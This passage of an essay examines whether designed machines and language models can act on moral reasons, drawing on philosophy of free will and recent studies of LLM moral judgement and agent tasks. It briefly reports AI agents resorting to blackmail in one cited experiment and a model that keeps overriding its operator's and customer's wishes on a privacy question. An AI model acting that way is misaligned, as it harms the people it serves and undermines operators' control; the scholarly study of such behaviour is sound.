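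The excuse doesn't seem to depend on determinism either. In another version, a woman called Paru undergoes the same treatment as Sally, but it is undetermined whether she will kill one of her twin neighbours, kill the other, or faint. She kills one of them. The indeterminacy hardly makes her more to blame than Sally. De Marco and Cyr caution that they know of only one undetermined case in which the manipulator designs someone from the start, and that such a case is hard to make convincing. A libertarian could therefore say that a designed being with real freedom of choice would be responsible. But it would need more freedom than the weighted-random sitter has, because engineers chose that sitter's odds as well as its points.

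### Ted's robot

Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Wolf's Argument and the Problem of Original Agency*, an online teaching text, argues that machines' agency is only borrowed. It starts with the philosopher Susan Wolf's imagined android, whose programmer supplies every thought and choice from moment to moment. Wolf thinks it would be irrational to resent anything the android did. The text replies that the android is a remote-controlled vehicle, so resenting it makes sense as a way of resenting its operator. A robot that runs on its own after its programmer has left is a harder case.

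In one example, a paranoid survivalist named Ted rigs up a gun with strings and pulleys so that it fires when anyone opens his door. Later he builds a robot, R2D3, which scans faces and shoots anyone who isn't in its database of friends. It adds a new friend whenever Ted opens the door himself and speaks to a visitor in a normal tone. The postman is in the database, but when he falls ill, R2D3 kills his substitute.

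We would send Ted to a secure hospital and R2D3 to the scrap heap, for the same reason we would take down the strings. The text concludes that anything designed and programmed has only derived agency, which comes from its designer. Since a real agent needs original agency, no machine can be one. Even if R2D3 had unexpectedly spared the substitute, Ted would have got the credit.

R2D3 can compare faces, but nothing in it represents a stranger's life as a reason not to shoot. It therefore doesn't act for moral reasons, whoever built it, so it is a poor test of whether being designed matters. To show that being designed is the problem, we would need a robot that can weigh such reasons and still seems to have no agency beyond Ted's. Blaming Ted doesn't settle the matter, because two parties can be responsible for the same death. If Ted had raised a son to shoot strangers, we would blame Ted without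 concluding that the son was incapable of acting.

Berkich (2018), in *Machine Intentions*, says that sceptics about original machine agency need to name a property that every agent must have and no machine can have. Most of the candidates are capacities that sceptics say robots lack, and roboticists reply that they will build them into the next model.

### Values the machine did not choose

In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, Hakli and Mäkelä try to avoid this exchange by granting the robot every capacity that people think a responsible agent needs, including consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect on its own values. They argue that the robot would still not be responsible, because of how it acquired those capacities.

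Hakli and Mäkelä rely on another of Mele's examples. Ann is a philosopher who happily works twelve hours a day. Beth, an equally talented colleague, values many things above philosophy, for reasons she has worked out over years. Their dean hires brainwashers, who replace Beth's values with Ann's. Beth now loves the long hours and, on reflection, approves of her new life. Mele thinks that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not. On his account, a value isn't authentically someone's own if her psychology leaves her no way to get rid of it and she didn't arrange this herself. He thinks this could also be true of values that a devil built into an agent when creating it. Hakli and Mäkelä say that robots are in this position.

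Their argument rests on the kind of determination, not on determinism itself, since they accept that genes and upbringing may determine what people are like.

But it is hard to define compelled values in a way that covers robots and not people. Hakli and Mäkelä say that the source of a compelled value need not be an agent. Evolution could then be a source, and the neighbour's concern for children, which she didn't choose either, might also count as compelled. Hakli and Mäkelä contrast robots with a man who takes his values from a tyrannical father and becomes a mercenary. After a few years he grows uneasy about the killing, questions everything he has believed and becomes a peace activist. They wonder whether we can even imagine this of a robot. But the mercenary stands apart because he could examine his values and give them up. His father's influence was hardly a better origin for them than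 a programmer's would be, and Hakli and Mäkelä have already granted that the robot can examine its values.

They could reply that the robot would judge its values by standards its engineers had also installed, much as Beth's reflection only confirms the values the brainwashers gave her. But the mercenary didn't choose the standards behind his unease either. Beth's case seems worse partly because the brainwashers destroyed values she had already worked out. A new robot has no such values to destroy, although Mele's example of the devil suggests that he wouldn't see this as the only difference.

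We can instead ask what an agent can do with the values it starts with. The determined sitter does badly here, because it can't question its own points. Suppose the engineers let it keep records. After a year it finds that children who refused to drink became much sicker than children who only had a high temperature, so it raises the points for refusing to drink. It has then corrected its designers by using the concern for the child that they also gave it. It may be unable to give up that concern, but the same is true of the neighbour, and few parents would want a sitter who could give it up.

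### Does it help if the machine learned its values?

That sitter learned one of its weights from experience, but according to the text from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, this doesn't make the weight more its own. On its view, a machine trained by reward and punishment gets its agency from whoever rewards and punishes it, and one produced by directed evolution gets it from whoever directs the process. Hakli and Mäkelä point out that a learning robot still needs some goal, such as a score to maximise, or it would have no motive to do anything, including learn. Somebody has to supply that goal, and it guides everything the robot learns afterwards.

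They are right that learning isn't enough. Suppose a sitter starts with no points for anything and adjusts them to earn better ratings from parents. Some parents leave one star when they receive the bill for a doctor's visit, so the sitter learns to wait longer before calling the doctor. No engineer chose this policy, but it makes the sitter less responsive to the child's needs than one whose engineers had typed in sensible points at the start.

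Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, agrees that designed systems are generally not autonomous, but thinks some kinds of design might produce autonomous ones. The method Gudmunsen finds most promising is to let artificial organisms evolve until they respond to moral reasons, which would make their values less directly a designer's choice. It isn't obvious why this would help. Nobody chose Natalie's new values either, and they seem no more her own than Sally's values are Sally's. An evolved robot that could not examine its values would be no better off than a programmed one with the same limitation. Learning matters more when it lets a machine find mistakes in what it was given, as the record-keeping sitter did.

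### Does weighing pain require feeling it?

The neighbour knows what a bad headache is like, whereas the sitter may have only a number. Many philosophers think a number isn't enough without phenomenal consciousness, the felt side of experience. Semler (2025) brings together their arguments and tries to answer them in a doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency*. Access consciousness, by contrast, means that the content of a mental state is available for things like reasoning and memory. Semler agrees that a moral agent, one that can act morally well or badly, needs access consciousness, but she denies that it needs to feel anything.

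Carissa Véliz calls algorithms "moral zombies" because they are not sentient, and argues that responding to a moral reason involves feeling its pull. Raffaele Rodogno makes a similar point about moral concepts. He imagines a blind woman with a device that identifies the light frequencies of whatever she touches. She can tell which things are red, but she misses the connections between colours and moods, because these depend on what colours look like. Rodogno thinks someone who has never felt a moral emotion similarly misses part of what "wrong" means.

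Semler thinks this standard is too high. Nobody has a complete grasp of any concept, and the blind woman can still learn that blue makes people calm, and why. We can think about other people's pain without feeling it, and someone who has never lost anyone can have the concept of grief. Semler quotes Lidal Dror's remark about social oppression that what matters is that someone was hurt, and perhaps how much, rather than exactly what the hurt feels like. By that standard, the sitter would need to know that the child is in pain, how bad it is and what would relieve it.

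These examples show that people can understand feelings they have never had. They don't show that something which has never felt anything could do the same, since a person who has never grieved has presumably been sad. Semler considers the idea that understanding requires some basic capacity for feeling. She replies that our own experience often contributes little to our understanding, because having been sad doesn't entitle anyone to claim to understand depression. But that shows only that a little experience may not be enough for understanding, and some may still be necessary.

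She makes a better case by listing what a moral agent has to be able to do:

- It must act, which takes beliefs, desires and intentions. Someone can believe that Switzerland is a country without any particular feeling.
- It must have moral concepts, so that it can tell a moral rule from a mere convention.
- It must respond to moral reasons. This involves noticing facts that matter morally, treating them as counting for or against an act, and deciding accordingly.
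- It must have moral understanding, which it shows by explaining its decisions and coping with new situations.

Semler argues that feeling is not strictly necessary for any of these. If we learned that a woman had made a series of sensible moral decisions without any feelings influencing her, we wouldn't conclude that she had been unresponsive to reasons. Feelings help people to notice what others need and to care about it, but they can also mislead. We often feel that we understand something when we don't.

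Semler concludes that AI systems could be moral agents in principle, but that existing ones are not, because they lack the mental states needed for intentional action and have only minimal moral competence. She adds that even an artificial moral agent could not fill every role in the moral community if it were not conscious. Real friendship, for example, may require feelings on both sides.

In 2004, Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders proposed a broader idea of moral agency that does not require consciousness and separates being a moral agent from being morally responsible. They thought that focusing too much on individual human agents makes it harder to study how morality can be distributed across many parties. Semler calls such accounts highly revisionary and deliberately uses more demanding conditions.

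A broad definition includes more machines but may fail to distinguish between them. If the right behaviour were enough, the look-up sitter with a complete table would be as much a moral agent as the determined sitter. Gudmunsen also denies that consciousness is necessary, but requires intentional states such as beliefs, which a system has because of how it works. Søvik's non-conscious robot also becomes an agent through what happens inside it. On these views, we can explain why the table is not enough without asking whether either sitter feels anything.

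Lynne Rudder Baker argued in 1981 that a machine can't act at all, because it lacks a first-person point of view. On her account, to form an intention is to think "I shall do this" from that point of view, and no amount of information about itself would let a machine do this. Berkich replies that Davidson's account of acting for a reason doesn't require such thoughts. The sitter has to represent that dialling will reach a doctor, and perhaps also represent itself, but it need not be self-conscious. Berkich imagines a caveman who has to think "I shall climb this tree" before he can flee from a sabre-toothed tiger, which delays his escape. Baker later accepted that a dog digging up a buried bone is reasoning from its own point of view, even though it has no concept of itself.

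### Blame and moral worth

Even if the sitter can act for reasons, blaming it may make no sense. On Semler's account, a machine could act wrongly if it acted intentionally and had moral concepts, but to be accountable it would also need to understand moral reasons and respond to them. Some forms of blame seem to require feeling as well. According to Hakli and Mäkelä, Robert Sparrow argues that it is difficult to hold a robot responsible if it can't suffer, because responsibility requires that punishment at least be conceivable. Semler accepts that retributive punishment, which is meant to give wrongdoers the suffering they deserve, seems to depend on consciousness.

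Design raises a different difficulty about blame. Patrick Todd imagines that God creates a deterministic universe knowing that Ernie will murder a man for selfish reasons. It seems absurd for God to blame Ernie, and Todd thinks the best explanation is that Ernie isn't blameworthy. Matt King objects that if Ernie weren't blameworthy, it would be wrong for anyone to blame him, so Todd's explanation can't explain what is especially wrong with God blaming him. King's point also applies to a manufacturer that gives fever too few points and then scolds the sitter for waiting. The manufacturer's own part in what happened can explain why the scolding is absurd, whether or not the sitter deserves blame from anyone else.

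Moral worth is the credit an act earns when someone does it for the reasons that make it right. If the neighbour rings the doctor only because she is in love with him, the child still gets help, but the neighbour earns little credit. Mele's case of Chuck bears on designed agents. Chuck is a killer who worked hard to become wholehearted about his cruelty. Psychologists give him Sally's gentle values, and he starts doing charitable deeds that would once have been unthinkable to him. Some philosophers think Chuck deserves praise, but De Marco and Cyr expect many people to think he deserves none.

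Engineers who build a kind robot do something similar, but they don't erase an earlier character. We can refuse Chuck credit and still accept that he helps people because they need help. Likewise, the sitter may call the doctor because the child is ill, even if the parents think only the engineers deserve thanks.

A lack of feeling may threaten the moral worth of a machine's actions more than its ability to act for reasons. If Arpaly's view of praise also applies to machines, the sitter could earn credit for its call without any self-awareness, as long as the child's need moved it to call. But someone may think that caring about a child's pain partly means being distressed by it. On that view, a sitter that feels nothing doesn't care about the child the way the neighbour does, however well it responds.

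Making the sitter's choice undetermined wouldn't answer either objection. The weighted-random sitter uses the same points, chosen by the same engineers, and quantum noise gives us no reason to think that the sitter feels anything. Conversely, if the neighbour's world turned out to be deterministic, she would still know what a bad headache is like, and she could still look back on the evening and decide that she should call the doctor sooner next time.

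## Do today's AI systems act on moral reasons?

We know how the determined sitter works because we invented it, points and all. Nobody typed points for fever and thirst into ChatGPT or Claude. These assistants run on large language models, networks of numbers that learned to continue text and then had further training in how to answer people. Engineers can print out every number without being able to tell which of them, if any, stand for a child's pain. So we have to find out by experiment whether such a system acts on moral reasons. Three kinds of result would count as evidence that it does:

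1. Its judgements change when morally relevant facts change, and stay the same when only the wording changes.
2. The reasons it states are the ones that produced its answer.
3. It has internal states that represent those reasons, and altering them alters what it does.

Responding to the right facts is the outward sign that a system is responsive to reasons, but a system that looked up every answer in a complete table would show the same sign. The reasons a system gives and its internal states therefore also matter when judging whether it is responsive to reasons.

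Haas, Bridgers and colleagues (2026), a group that includes researchers at Google DeepMind, make a related distinction in *Nature*. A model shows moral performance if its answers are morally appropriate, and moral competence if it gives them because of morally relevant considerations. For example, lying to your spouse is usually wrong but usually fine if it protects a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference (UAB Reporter, 2026, the news site of one co-author's university). The group wants tests that vary both morally relevant and irrelevant details within the same question. It also wants cases that don't appear in the models' training text, such as one about an unusual family relationship created by artificial insemination.

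### Saying no and doing nothing

In the first study of *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025), 285 Americans and four models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1) answered 13 moral dilemmas and nine problems that set self-interest against the good of a group. The models were more altruistic than the people, but mainly when altruism meant doing nothing. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, the models chose the altruistic option 99.25% of the time on average in those cases, and about half the time when it meant acting. People chose it about half the time either way.

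In a later study, researchers put everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum to AI models and 491 people. They asked whether it was wrong to do something, and separately whether it was wrong not to do it. People's answers differed by 4.6 percentage points on average between the two forms of the question. The models' answers differed by between 9.8 and 33.7 points, and leaned towards "no". A parent who asked such a model "Should I call the doctor?" and then "Should I hold off calling the doctor?" might get a "no" to both.

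*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested the preference for doing nothing on a larger scale, with 218 pairs of scenarios. In one pair, a friend can kill a badly injured deer to end its pain. In the first version, the friend is waiting for your approval, and the model has to say whether you should give it. In the second, the friend is about to go ahead, and the model has to say whether you should stop them. Answering "no" both times leaves the deer alive in the first version and dead in the second.

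| Model | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.8% | 4.6% | 65.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 27.4% | 8.4% | 64.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 16.5% | 1.4% | 82.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |

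Answers chosen by coin toss would be "no" to both a quarter of the time, so three of these models did much worse than chance. Within each family, the larger model was more consistent. Gemini 2.0 Flash rarely answered "no" twice, but it often answered "yes" twice, which is just as inconsistent about the deer. Lee and colleagues deliberately chose hard cases, keeping only scenarios on which a model gave conflicting answers when playing five kinds of moral philosopher. The average rate of double "no" answers was about 30% on these scenarios, against 12% on a sample of those they discarded.

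Saying "no" twice may not always be a mistake. Many people think we answer more for what we do than for what we allow, and on that view it matters morally whether the deer dies on your instruction. Someone who holds this view could refuse to give the instruction and also refuse to interfere. The tendency to favour the word "no" is much harder to defend, because the word itself has no moral importance.

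### What moves the answer?

In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that models' answers to moral questions were highly sensitive to changes in wording as small as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier claims about models' moral judgements could not be upheld.

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tried to separate these influences in ten newer models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, using 20 dilemmas and 1.35 million trials. A "yes" may reflect a bias towards the word, towards the option printed first, or towards agreeing with whatever the question proposes, so Huang varied each independently. With reasoning switched off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 91 points less likely to endorse a course of action when doing so required answering "yes" rather than "no". The word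 accounted for 70 of those points and the printed position for 21, although Huang notes that this result is based on fewer usable answers than planned.

GPT-5.6 Luna looked almost unbiased on the same comparison. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels, it showed a bias of 0.42, out of a maximum of 1, towards affirming whatever the question proposed. So a model can pass the usual check of flipping the question and still have a large bias.

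Letting models reason before they answer helps, though unevenly. It shrank Sonnet 4.5's 91-point gap by 70 points and cut Luna's pull from 0.42 to 0.22. In an older comparison, *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, the early reasoning model o1-mini was more consistent than GPT-4o on one dilemma and less consistent on another. When asked 1,000 times whether to divert a runaway trolley, GPT-4o said "yes" 41.5% of the time and "no" 30.7%, while o1-mini said "yes" 99.2% of the time. But on whether to push a man off a footbridge, GPT-4o said "no" 89% of the time, while o1-mini said "yes" 40.1% of the time, said "no" 19.4%, and often refused to answer.

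Huang also found a more stable pattern when the models stated decisions in their own words, without fixed answers to choose from. A separate model classified these decisions, and two different classifiers both found a clear decision in 97.5% of about 23,000 responses. The decisions closely matched the ratings that the same models had given the options in separate conversations, with a median correlation of 0.87. That would be surprising if the models had no settled view of the dilemmas and were only reacting to the answer format. But Huang never changed the text of the stories, so we can't tell from this result whether the models would keep the same view if the stories were told differently.

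A model that weighs moral values should also be able to rank them. If it rates harming bystanders as worse than betraying allies, and betraying allies as worse than destroying a shrine, it should rate harming bystanders as worse than destroying a shrine. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested this on GPT-5.2 and on versions of Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok and Llama 4, all run without reasoning. The models compared violations of seven moral principles in pairs, across 12 sets of short scenarios. This gave 60 sets of choices, one for each model on each set of scenarios, and 36 of them fitted a single ranking.

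That is far more order than chance would produce. Seven principles make 21 pairs, and if a coin decided each pair, the results would fit a ranking about once in 416 attempts. But the results depended on more than the values. When the researchers swapped which violation came first in each pair, the ranking or the pattern of inconsistencies changed in 26 of 30 cases. In one of Grok's sets, physical harm went from the worst violation to the second least bad, and most of the other principles also changed places. GPT-5.2 was the most stable, with no change in three of its six cases.

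Averaging a model's answers hides this inconsistency. When Wasson and colleagues pooled each model's answers, four of the five models had a clear ranking with physical harm at the top, much like most people's. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the pooled ranking matched none of the rankings from the separate sets of answers. A parent who asks for advice one evening gets just one of those answers, so the average offers little reassurance. Wasson and colleagues acknowledge that people's moral choices also shift with framing and order, so this failure alone doesn't distinguish the models from the neighbour.

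### When the model has to do something

Answering a question about a dilemma is different from acting in one. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) gave nine models simulated jobs in which they could act by using a software tool. In one, an agent monitoring a chemical leak has orders to wait for legal review, but an engineer asks it to intervene. In another, a support agent can recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer who has turned one down because of the cost. In the third, a financial company's agent has instructions to send customers a link to its privacy policy, but a customer wants a direct answer.

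Libert and colleagues worded each job in five ways, keeping the facts the same. They also raised the stakes in five steps, for example by increasing the price of the upgrade from a trivial fee to half the customer's monthly pension. They ran each model 10,500 times.

The models mostly responded sensibly to the stakes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the upgrade in 96% of runs at the lowest price and in 2% at the highest. In 22 of the 27 combinations of model and job, behaviour either moved fairly steadily in one direction as the stakes rose or stayed about the same. GPT-5.4 was an exception on the upgrade job. It recommended the upgrade less often as the price rose, but more often again at the highest price.

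The same models reacted strongly to wording. For eight of the nine, rewording at least one job without changing any relevant fact moved the rate of some action by more than 50 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest swing, at 99 points. So this model can respond almost perfectly to a pensioner's budget in one respect and still do nearly the opposite of what it did before when someone rephrases the situation.

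Results from one job didn't carry over to another either. On an overall score from 0 to 1, Llama 3.3 got 1.00 for the chemical leak and 0.36 for the privacy question. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 0.99 and 0.21. Some of the high scores are also less impressive than they look, because several smaller models did what the engineer asked however bad the leak was, which counts as perfectly consistent. Those models did get it right when extra information settled the matter, so they weren't ignoring the facts altogether.

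Consistency can get in the way of responding to reasons, as when a babysitter follows a sensible rule about fevers even after a doctor has called to explain why it doesn't apply that night. Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always gave the customer the privacy details directly, which is a defensible policy. In some runs, the legal team told it that its internal documents contained errors, and the customer said they would rather read the policy online, but it still insisted on giving the details.

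Each run was a scripted story with one decision at the end, so it may not show how an agent would behave over a whole evening. But Libert and colleagues cite similar results from other experiments with agents. In one, calling an agent "the AI system" instead of giving it a name had a larger effect on how often it resorted to blackmail than removing the conflict that gave it a motive.

### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

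*Moral Agency in Silico* was an early attempt to show that language models respond to reasons. Porter (2024) set four models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, to their least random setting and asked them whether a self-driving car should run over two pedestrians or go off a cliff and kill its passenger. The models had to rate each outcome from −100 to +100 and choose on that basis. All four sacrificed the passenger, but they ran over the pedestrians when Porter told them that the passenger was their mother. Porter then added pedestrians until each model changed its choice, introduced friends who pleaded with it, and finally asked it to look for inconsistencies in its decisions.

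Porter concludes that the models weighed options, adjusted to new information and experienced discomfort at their own inconsistency, and so showed key features of the kind of free will that compatibilists accept. The evidence is mostly what the models wrote about themselves after Porter asked them to find inconsistencies and describe any discomfort, so it isn't surprising that they reported both.

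The values the models gave are more revealing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated running over the same two pedestrians at −80 when the passenger was a stranger and at +20 when the passenger was its mother. We can't tell from the transcript whether the second figure includes the benefit of saving her or whether the model was already going to save her and produced a number to match.

The friends' pleas raised the number of pedestrians at which Claude 3.5 Sonnet would sacrifice its mother from 20 to 500. Porter counts adjusting to social pressure as responding to reasons, but the number of strangers' lives that outweighs one life shouldn't depend on who is pleading. The models' later responses described the pressure as having influenced them too much. By the standard that decisions should change with relevant facts but not irrelevant ones, this part of the experiment also counts against the models.

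To find out whether a stated reason is the real one, we have to change something and see what follows. Suppose a sitter built on a language model writes "the child won't drink, so I should call" and then calls. An experimenter could replace that line with "the child is drinking normally" and see whether the sitter still calls. Or the experimenter could introduce an irrelevant influence, such as listing "call" first among the options, and, if that changes the decision, check whether the sitter's explanation mentions the order.

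Newer studies give some indirect evidence. Lee and colleagues found that models answered the two versions of a scenario more consistently when asked to consider moral principles first. This suggests that written reasoning can affect the answer, but it doesn't show that the principles made the difference, since any reasoning before answering might have helped. In some cases, the models also became more likely to answer "yes" to both versions.

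Asking models about their values in general seems less informative. Wasson and colleagues cite research in which the values that models reported didn't predict their later judgements. The ratings that Huang's models gave to particular options did predict their decisions in the same dilemmas. But a rating can predict a decision without causing it, because the two may agree simply because the model is consistent.

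Models sometimes write no reasoning for an explanation to report. When Huang asked several models to reason with low effort, Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced no reasoning text in 96.5% of calls, and Claude Sonnet 5 produced none in 99.1%. If we then asked either model for its reasons, it would have to compose them on the spot. They might still be accurate, as the neighbour's would be if she had rung the doctor without stopping to think. But if the word "yes" had tipped the answer, an explanation that mentioned only the patient would leave out what made the difference.

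### Changing what happens inside

With the determined sitter, we could find the points for refusing to drink and change them. A language model has no such labelled entry, but researchers can look for a pattern of activity that appears whenever a text describes someone in need, and then strengthen or suppress it. If the pattern represents a reason to help, suppressing it should make the model less likely to help in many different situations where someone is in need, without changing its other decisions. Suppressing it should also affect what an agent does, and not only how often it uses words like "suffering". An equally large but arbitrary change to the network should not have the same effect. If it does, the experiment might only show that interfering with the model breaks it.

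The final study by Cheung and colleagues made a much cruder comparison, between three versions of Llama 3.1 (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*). The version trained to be a chatbot was strongly biased towards inaction and towards answering "no". The original version, which had only learned to continue text, was not, and neither was a version trained on data from psychology experiments. So the biases probably came from the training that was meant to make the model behave well. Changing a model's insides can therefore change its moral judgements, but such training can alter numbers throughout the network, so the comparison doesn't identify a state that represents any particular reason.

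Looking inside the models could also help explain the agents' strange behaviour. Libert and colleagues suggest that a model may have a settled policy that the wording partly obscures, or it may have no such policy, and the wording may be part of what decides its verdicts. In the first case, training might bring the policy out. In the second, they think training a model's outputs can't fix the problem, and only limits on how people use the model will help.

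Huang's results support the first possibility for familiar dilemmas, since three quite different ways of asking gave much the same answer. The results of Libert and colleagues make it harder to believe for agents, whose behaviour changed when the story was reworded. Both could be right, because a model might have a stable response to one telling of a story and a different stable response to another. Testing only one telling would then make the response look like a settled view.

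### Functional free will or good imitation?

According to List, Martela argued in 2025 that agents built on language models already have "functional free will", because they meet List's three conditions of intentional agency, alternatives and control. List broadly agrees with the approach but makes no such claim about current systems. He also dislikes Martela's contrast between "functional" and "physical" free will, because it could suggest that the functional kind is second best.

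On List's approach, whether a system is an agent depends on how well we can explain it as one, and the experimental results are mixed. We can explain why Claude Sonnet 4.6 stopped recommending the upgrade as the price rose by assuming that it wanted to protect a pensioner's budget. The same kind of explanation fails when a rewording that keeps the same facts reverses a model's behaviour, because nothing the model could plausibly want has changed. Martela's claim is therefore more convincing for some models in some jobs than for agents built on language models in general. The claim also requires a model's intentional states to make the difference to what it does, and fluent talk about goals can't establish that.

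A model trained on many moral arguments may reproduce their form without reasoning about the case it is given. Haas and colleagues call this the facsimile problem. A fluent justification is poor evidence that the model has reasoned. In *A moral Turing test*, people often struggled to distinguish human justifications from those written by GPT-3.5, a much weaker model than today's.

But learning from others doesn't rule out responding to reasons, either for the neighbour or for a model. The test is whether the model can tell when a new case differs from the ones it learned from. By that test, Sonnet seems to have done better with the upgrade price than when it refused to reconsider the privacy details.

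*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that current models would not meet a stricter standard of moral competence that requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others. May, the philosopher who worked with the DeepMind group, also doubts that current systems are morally competent, though he thinks future ones might be.

Most of these experiments also make the model's task easier. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) point out in *Discerning What Matters* that standard tests present a tidy scenario with its moral features already highlighted. They propose also testing whether a model can identify those features itself and recognise when it needs more information. Libert and colleagues report that the models Kilov's group tested had trouble finding what mattered among irrelevant details. A babysitter, by contrast, has to notice the full cup on the bedside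 table, or think to ask, to find out that a child has stopped drinking.

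## How do people judge determined and random agents?

Many arguments about free will depend on how we react to invented cases. Pereboom expects us to excuse Professor Plum, and van Inwagen expects anyone who watched Alice's replays to attribute her choice to chance. For about twenty years, philosophers and psychologists have tested such expectations by giving ordinary people short stories about humans or robots and asking how free, responsible or conscious the characters are.

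### Robots with feelings

*When Would a Robot Have Free Will?* (Nahmias, 2019), a blog post dated 1 April, introduced some of this research with a news story from Japan. The experiments are real, but the story, as Conscious Entities' *Feeling free* points out, was wholly fictional. In it, a robot carer gave in to a patient's request for a lethal dose of drugs, and the Japanese recognised the robot's responsibility for this.

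In one study, Joshua Shepherd asked people to imagine robots that look, talk and act just like humans. A robot called Sal finds a wallet and either steals it or returns it. People tended to call Sal free and responsible only if they had read that the robots were conscious.

In *When Do Robots Have Free Will?*, Nahmias, Allen and Loveall tried to find out which part of consciousness mattered to people's judgments. In their first study, 324 students read about either humans or robots doing the same things, such as freeing a dog's trapped paw or hesitating between two breakfast cereals. The students rated the robots lower on free will, responsibility, emotion and reasoning. Half the robot stories said the robots learned from experience, and the other half said their makers had programmed in everything they needed. This made no detectable difference, perhaps because people assume that all robots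 are pre-programmed and a few sentences don't change their minds.

In the second study, 278 students read about robots that really felt pain and emotions or robots that only seemed to. The students rated the feeling robots higher on free will, though the difference was barely statistically significant. The study found no clear difference in ratings of responsibility, which conflicts with Shepherd's result. It also found no clear difference in ratings of reasoning, on a scale that included the statement that the robots can act for reasons as humans do. So the students may have thought an unfeeling robot less free, but there is no sign that they thought it less able to act for reasons.

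Free-will ratings rose with ratings for emotions such as fear, guilt and pride. Once Nahmias and colleagues controlled for the emotion ratings, calling the robots conscious in the story made no further difference. Ratings for sensations, such as really hearing music, didn't predict free-will ratings in the same way. Nahmias and colleagues suggest that we see an agent as free only if its choices matter to it, which requires feelings. But the same students rated emotion and free will in one sitting, so the study can't show that one belief produced the other. Another explanation, from Conscious Entities, is that people see a choice as freer when nobody can calculate the right answer. Choosing a lover would then seem freer than choosing an insurance policy, whatever the chooser feels.

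### The same inputs, a different act

*Determinism and attributions of consciousness* (Björnsson and Shepherd, 2020) comes closest to comparing our determined and weighted-random sitters. Björnsson and Shepherd asked people to imagine a humanoid machine that behaves almost exactly like a human. In one version, the same inputs always produce the same behaviour, while in the other they can produce different behaviour each time.

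In the first study, people rated how likely the machine was to have a conscious mental life, on a scale from 1 to 7. The deterministic machine averaged 2.5 and the indeterministic one 4.2. That question mentioned conscious decisions, so the question in the second study covered only seeing colours and feeling emotions. The deterministic machine still scored lower, averaging 2.7 against 4.0. In the third study, 152 people also rated several statements about agency.

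| Statement about the machines | Deterministic | Indeterministic |
|---|---|---|
| They have a conscious mental life | 3.1 | 3.7 |
| Their beliefs and wants explain what they do | 2.5 | 3.7 |
| They often deliberate and make choices | 2.3 | 4.1 |
| They know right from wrong | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| They have free will | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| They are morally responsible | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| Factors outside their control ultimately explain their behaviour | 5.5 | 4.5 |

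The indeterministic machine scored higher than the deterministic one on every measure. On free will and responsibility, though, it still scored somewhat below 4, the neutral point, while the deterministic machine scored well below it.

We can't assume that people would be as generous to the weighted-random sitter. Readers aren't told what settles the indeterministic machine's behaviour, so they could imagine something like a person making up her mind, rather than a noise source that sometimes overrules the machine's own judgement. The deterministic story may mislead in the other direction. It includes only inputs, but a deterministic robot with a memory can respond differently the second time it gets the same input. A machine that does the same thing each time sounds more like Dennett's digger wasp than a sitter that keeps records and corrects its points. Björnsson and Shepherd suspect that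 some people pictured the deterministic machine as simple-minded.

Another 148 people in the third study read about a machine whose makers understood all its mechanisms. In one version, the makers could predict and steer its behaviour, and in the other they couldn't. Neither version mentioned determinism. People rated the machine's free will at 2.9 in the first version and 3.9 in the second, but their ratings of its consciousness hardly differed. This fits the idea that people objected to the makers' power over the machine. If they were reacting to predictability alone, they would have to say that the weighted-random sitter gains some free will when its engineer loses the seed and can no longer predict what it will do.

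### What people expect a program to do

Children seem to have a less rigid idea of programming than adults do. In Flanagan, Rottman and Howard's *Do Children Ascribe the Ability to Choose to Humanoid Robots?*, 32 children aged five to seven watched videos of either a small humanoid robot called Robovie or a boy called Billy. Both characters always played a science game. Robovie was programmed to, and Billy's parents were scientists. The children then predicted, for three situations, whether the character would play the science game or a history game.

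When nothing prevented it, nearly all the children expected both Billy and Robovie to play the science game. When the science game was broken, they expected both to switch games. Their predictions for the two differed only when the science game would upset a playmate. In that case, they expected Billy to switch, but their predictions for Robovie were at chance level.

The children also said whether the character "chose to" or "had to" play the game. They were split in the first and third of these situations, and mostly said "had to" when the game was broken. Their answers were much the same for the robot and the boy, but the study had so few children that it could have missed a moderate difference between the two.

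*Children's Developing Beliefs About Agency and Free Will* (Flanagan and Kushnir, 2022) describes a follow-up that included adults. The adults expected the human, but not the robot, to spare the playmate's feelings. Unlike the children, they didn't expect the robot to switch even when the science game was broken.

The adults seem to have imagined something like the look-up sitter, which keeps dialling when the phone line is dead. Expecting a machine to behave this way is a prediction we can check against particular machines. It would be wrong about the determined sitter, which looks for other help.

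Ideas about human choice also change with age. According to Flanagan and Kushnir, four-year-olds tend to think that nobody can resist a tempting food or choose to break a moral rule. Older children increasingly think people can choose to do either. So a five-year-old who says that a robot "had to" do something may not mean what an adult would mean.

### Do people accept determinism even in a story?

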